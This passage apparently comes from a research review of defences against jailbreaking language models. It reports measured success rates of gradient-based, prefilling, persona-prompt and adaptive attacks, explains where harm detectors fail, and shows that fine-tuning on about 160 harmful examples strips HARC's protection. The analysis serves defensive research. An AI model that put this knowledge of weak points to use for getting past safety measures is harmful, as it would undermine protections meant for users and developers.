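| Gradient-based | 100 | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| Gradient-based, tuned against the defence | 100 | 15.0% | 1.0% |

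A gradient-based attack uses the model's gradients to choose text that makes a harmful answer more likely. The 16-point drop from 22.0% to 6.0% has a margin of error of about 9 points if the two measurements are independent, so the defence very probably helped. But Bosco and Srinivasan describe this attack as optimised through the model's computations, which doesn't establish that the optimisation included the defence.

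The last row shows the adaptive test, in which the detector fired on all 100 prompts and one attack succeeded, so the true success rate could be as high as about 5%. The judge used for these figures is better validated than most. Two people labelled 300 replies without knowing which condition they came from, and the judge matched their consensus on 94.8% of the 97 replies used for the comparison. Its errors counted safe replies as successful attacks.

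Even so, the gradient-based attacks were weak on this model before any defence was in place. They succeeded on 22.0% and 15.0% of requests, while forcing the opening of the reply succeeded on 98.0%. A determined attacker would start from whatever works best, so the two gradient-based results don't show how the defence would fare against the strongest adaptive attack. They are also weak evidence about persona prompts, which still succeeded 30% of the time without any tuning.

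The results are mainly evidence about the detector. A rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires did as well as steering, as Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge. If the detector misses a share $m$ of harmful prompts, and attacks succeed at the rate $a_0$ on missed prompts and $a_1$ on the rest, the overall rate is

$$m\,a_0 + (1 - m)\,a_1$$

With $a_0 = 98\%$ and $a_1 = 5\%$, the rate rises from 5% to 14.3% if the detector misses one prompt in ten. Detectors for other models were less reliable. The same kind of adaptive attack weakened the detector on a transformer, and in one test, optimising against the complete system raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the detector caught every request, but it never fired when the same requests came with a well-known persona prompt.

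Some detectors also responded to jailbreak templates themselves, whether or not the prompt inside was harmful. After training on plain harmful and harmless prompts, the detectors for two transformers fired on every harmless prompt inside a jailbreak template. Adding harmless prompts in such templates to the training data fixed this in both transformers, but not at one of the two places tested in a hybrid model.

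These lessons apply to HARC and LLM-VA only by analogy. Neither has a separate detector, but each relies on an internal harm signal that serves the same purpose and could fail in the same ways. It is unknown whether these signals would be more or less robust than Falcon-Mamba's detector.

### What access to the weights allows

Someone who has a model's weights can train it to answer harmful requests instead of searching for a clever prompt. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful prompts and answers. HARC's protection was gone after about 160 examples. Training HARC had used 12 harmful examples in each of 4,000 steps, or 48,000 counting repeats, so removing the protection took about 0.3% as many.

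They attribute this to how narrow HARC's change is. HARC raises projections onto a few directions and tries to leave everything else alone, so an attacker only has to lower those projections again. Harmful training examples would tend to push them all down together, and the effect would add up quickly. Circuit Breakers changes the activations for harmful text more broadly, with no single target direction to reverse, and it partly resisted the attack until about 400 examples. RepBend's attack success rate stayed at zero, but this version of the model already refused nearly everything.

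Ordinary fine-tuning complicates this account, because a model fine-tuned on the refusal text alone, without target directions, lost its protection at about the same point as HARC. HARC also doesn't change fewer weights than Circuit Breakers, since its adapters have a rank of 32 and Circuit Breakers uses a rank of 16. Another possible reason is that HARC and ordinary fine-tuning both leave the model able to write a harmful answer and only make it more likely to refuse. Circuit Breakers disrupts the processing of harmful answers, so an attacker has to repair that as well. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

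The difference between 160 and 400 examples is small for an attacker who has the weights, since neither requires much data or training. The LLM-VA paper reports no comparable test. An attacker could also skip the fine-tuning and download the original version of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which is still public. Changing such a model protects only the people who use the changed version. Resistance to fine-tuning matters more when a developer builds the defence into a new open model before its first release.

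Chua and colleagues expect HARC to be most useful behind a closed interface, where users can send prompts but can't compute gradients or change weights. The company running the model can apply the training itself, although nobody has published a test of HARC on such a model. The advantage shrinks if customers can fine-tune the model on their own data, because fine-tuning gives them some control over the weights. Even without fine-tuning, attackers can still adapt their prompts to the model's replies.

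### Why reasoning models are harder

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often much longer than the answer, before it replies. Each token of this reasoning becomes part of the input for the next. A model can start with a weak signal of harm, work out what the request is for, and refuse. It can also start by treating a request as suspicious and end up answering it. A vector read at the end of the prompt misses both changes because they happen later, during the reasoning.

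In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They changed its activations along a refusal direction and varied its chain of thought, and found that both affected refusal. The model's original reasoning helped it keep refusing when the researchers shifted its activations away from refusal. Reasoning written under altered activations preserved some of their effect after the activations returned to normal.

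Reasoning may make a model more resistant to tampering that changes only its activations, but the reasoning text then needs protection too. The same resistance could also weaken a defence that steers towards refusal, if the model's reasoning favours answering. This last point is an inference, because Yang and colleagues tested only changes away from refusal.

Taking the direction from the end of the chain of thought instead of the end of the prompt did not solve the problem. With the reasoning held fixed, the two directions controlled refusal about equally well. Yang and colleagues suggest a defence that skips the chain of thought when the activations already indicate refusal. This would prevent the model from reasoning its way to a harmful answer, but it would also remove reasoning that, in their experiments, helped the model keep refusing.

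Their evidence comes from one model, and they did not test whether particular steps in the reasoning caused the final decision. They also found that searching for typical refusal phrases, a common way to measure refusal, works badly on this model. On 50 responses that they labelled by hand, the search recognised only 36% of the refusals, compared with 84% for a safety classifier. Relying on the phrase search would therefore count many refusals as harmful answers.

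Zhang and colleagues list reasoning models as a limitation of LLM-VA and of vector steering in general. These methods would have to extract the vectors after the model finishes reasoning, which takes a lot of compute. LLM-VA uses 1,600 training prompts and runs for up to 30 rounds, so it would generate up to 48,000 responses if every round needed new ones. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per response, the reasoning alone would take up to 48 million tokens for one model.

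The other difficulty with reasoning models is randomness. A model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next because it reasoned differently. If it refuses a prompt 70% of the time, no classifier that sees only the prompt can predict the outcome correctly more than 70% of the time. The "answered" and "refused" labels that define LLM-VA's answer vector would depend partly on chance. Repeating each prompt and labelling it with the share of refusals would reduce the noise but multiply the compute required.

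HARC would also need changes for reasoning models. It takes its reply directions from the first 32 tokens after the prompt, which in a reasoning model would usually be the start of the chain of thought. The harmful content might appear hundreds of tokens later, in the reasoning or only in the answer. Training could cover several points in the output, but a model can discuss a danger in its reasoning because it is about to refuse. A harm signal there would have to distinguish discussing harm from preparing to cause it, and HARC's directions come from models that don't produce such reasoning.
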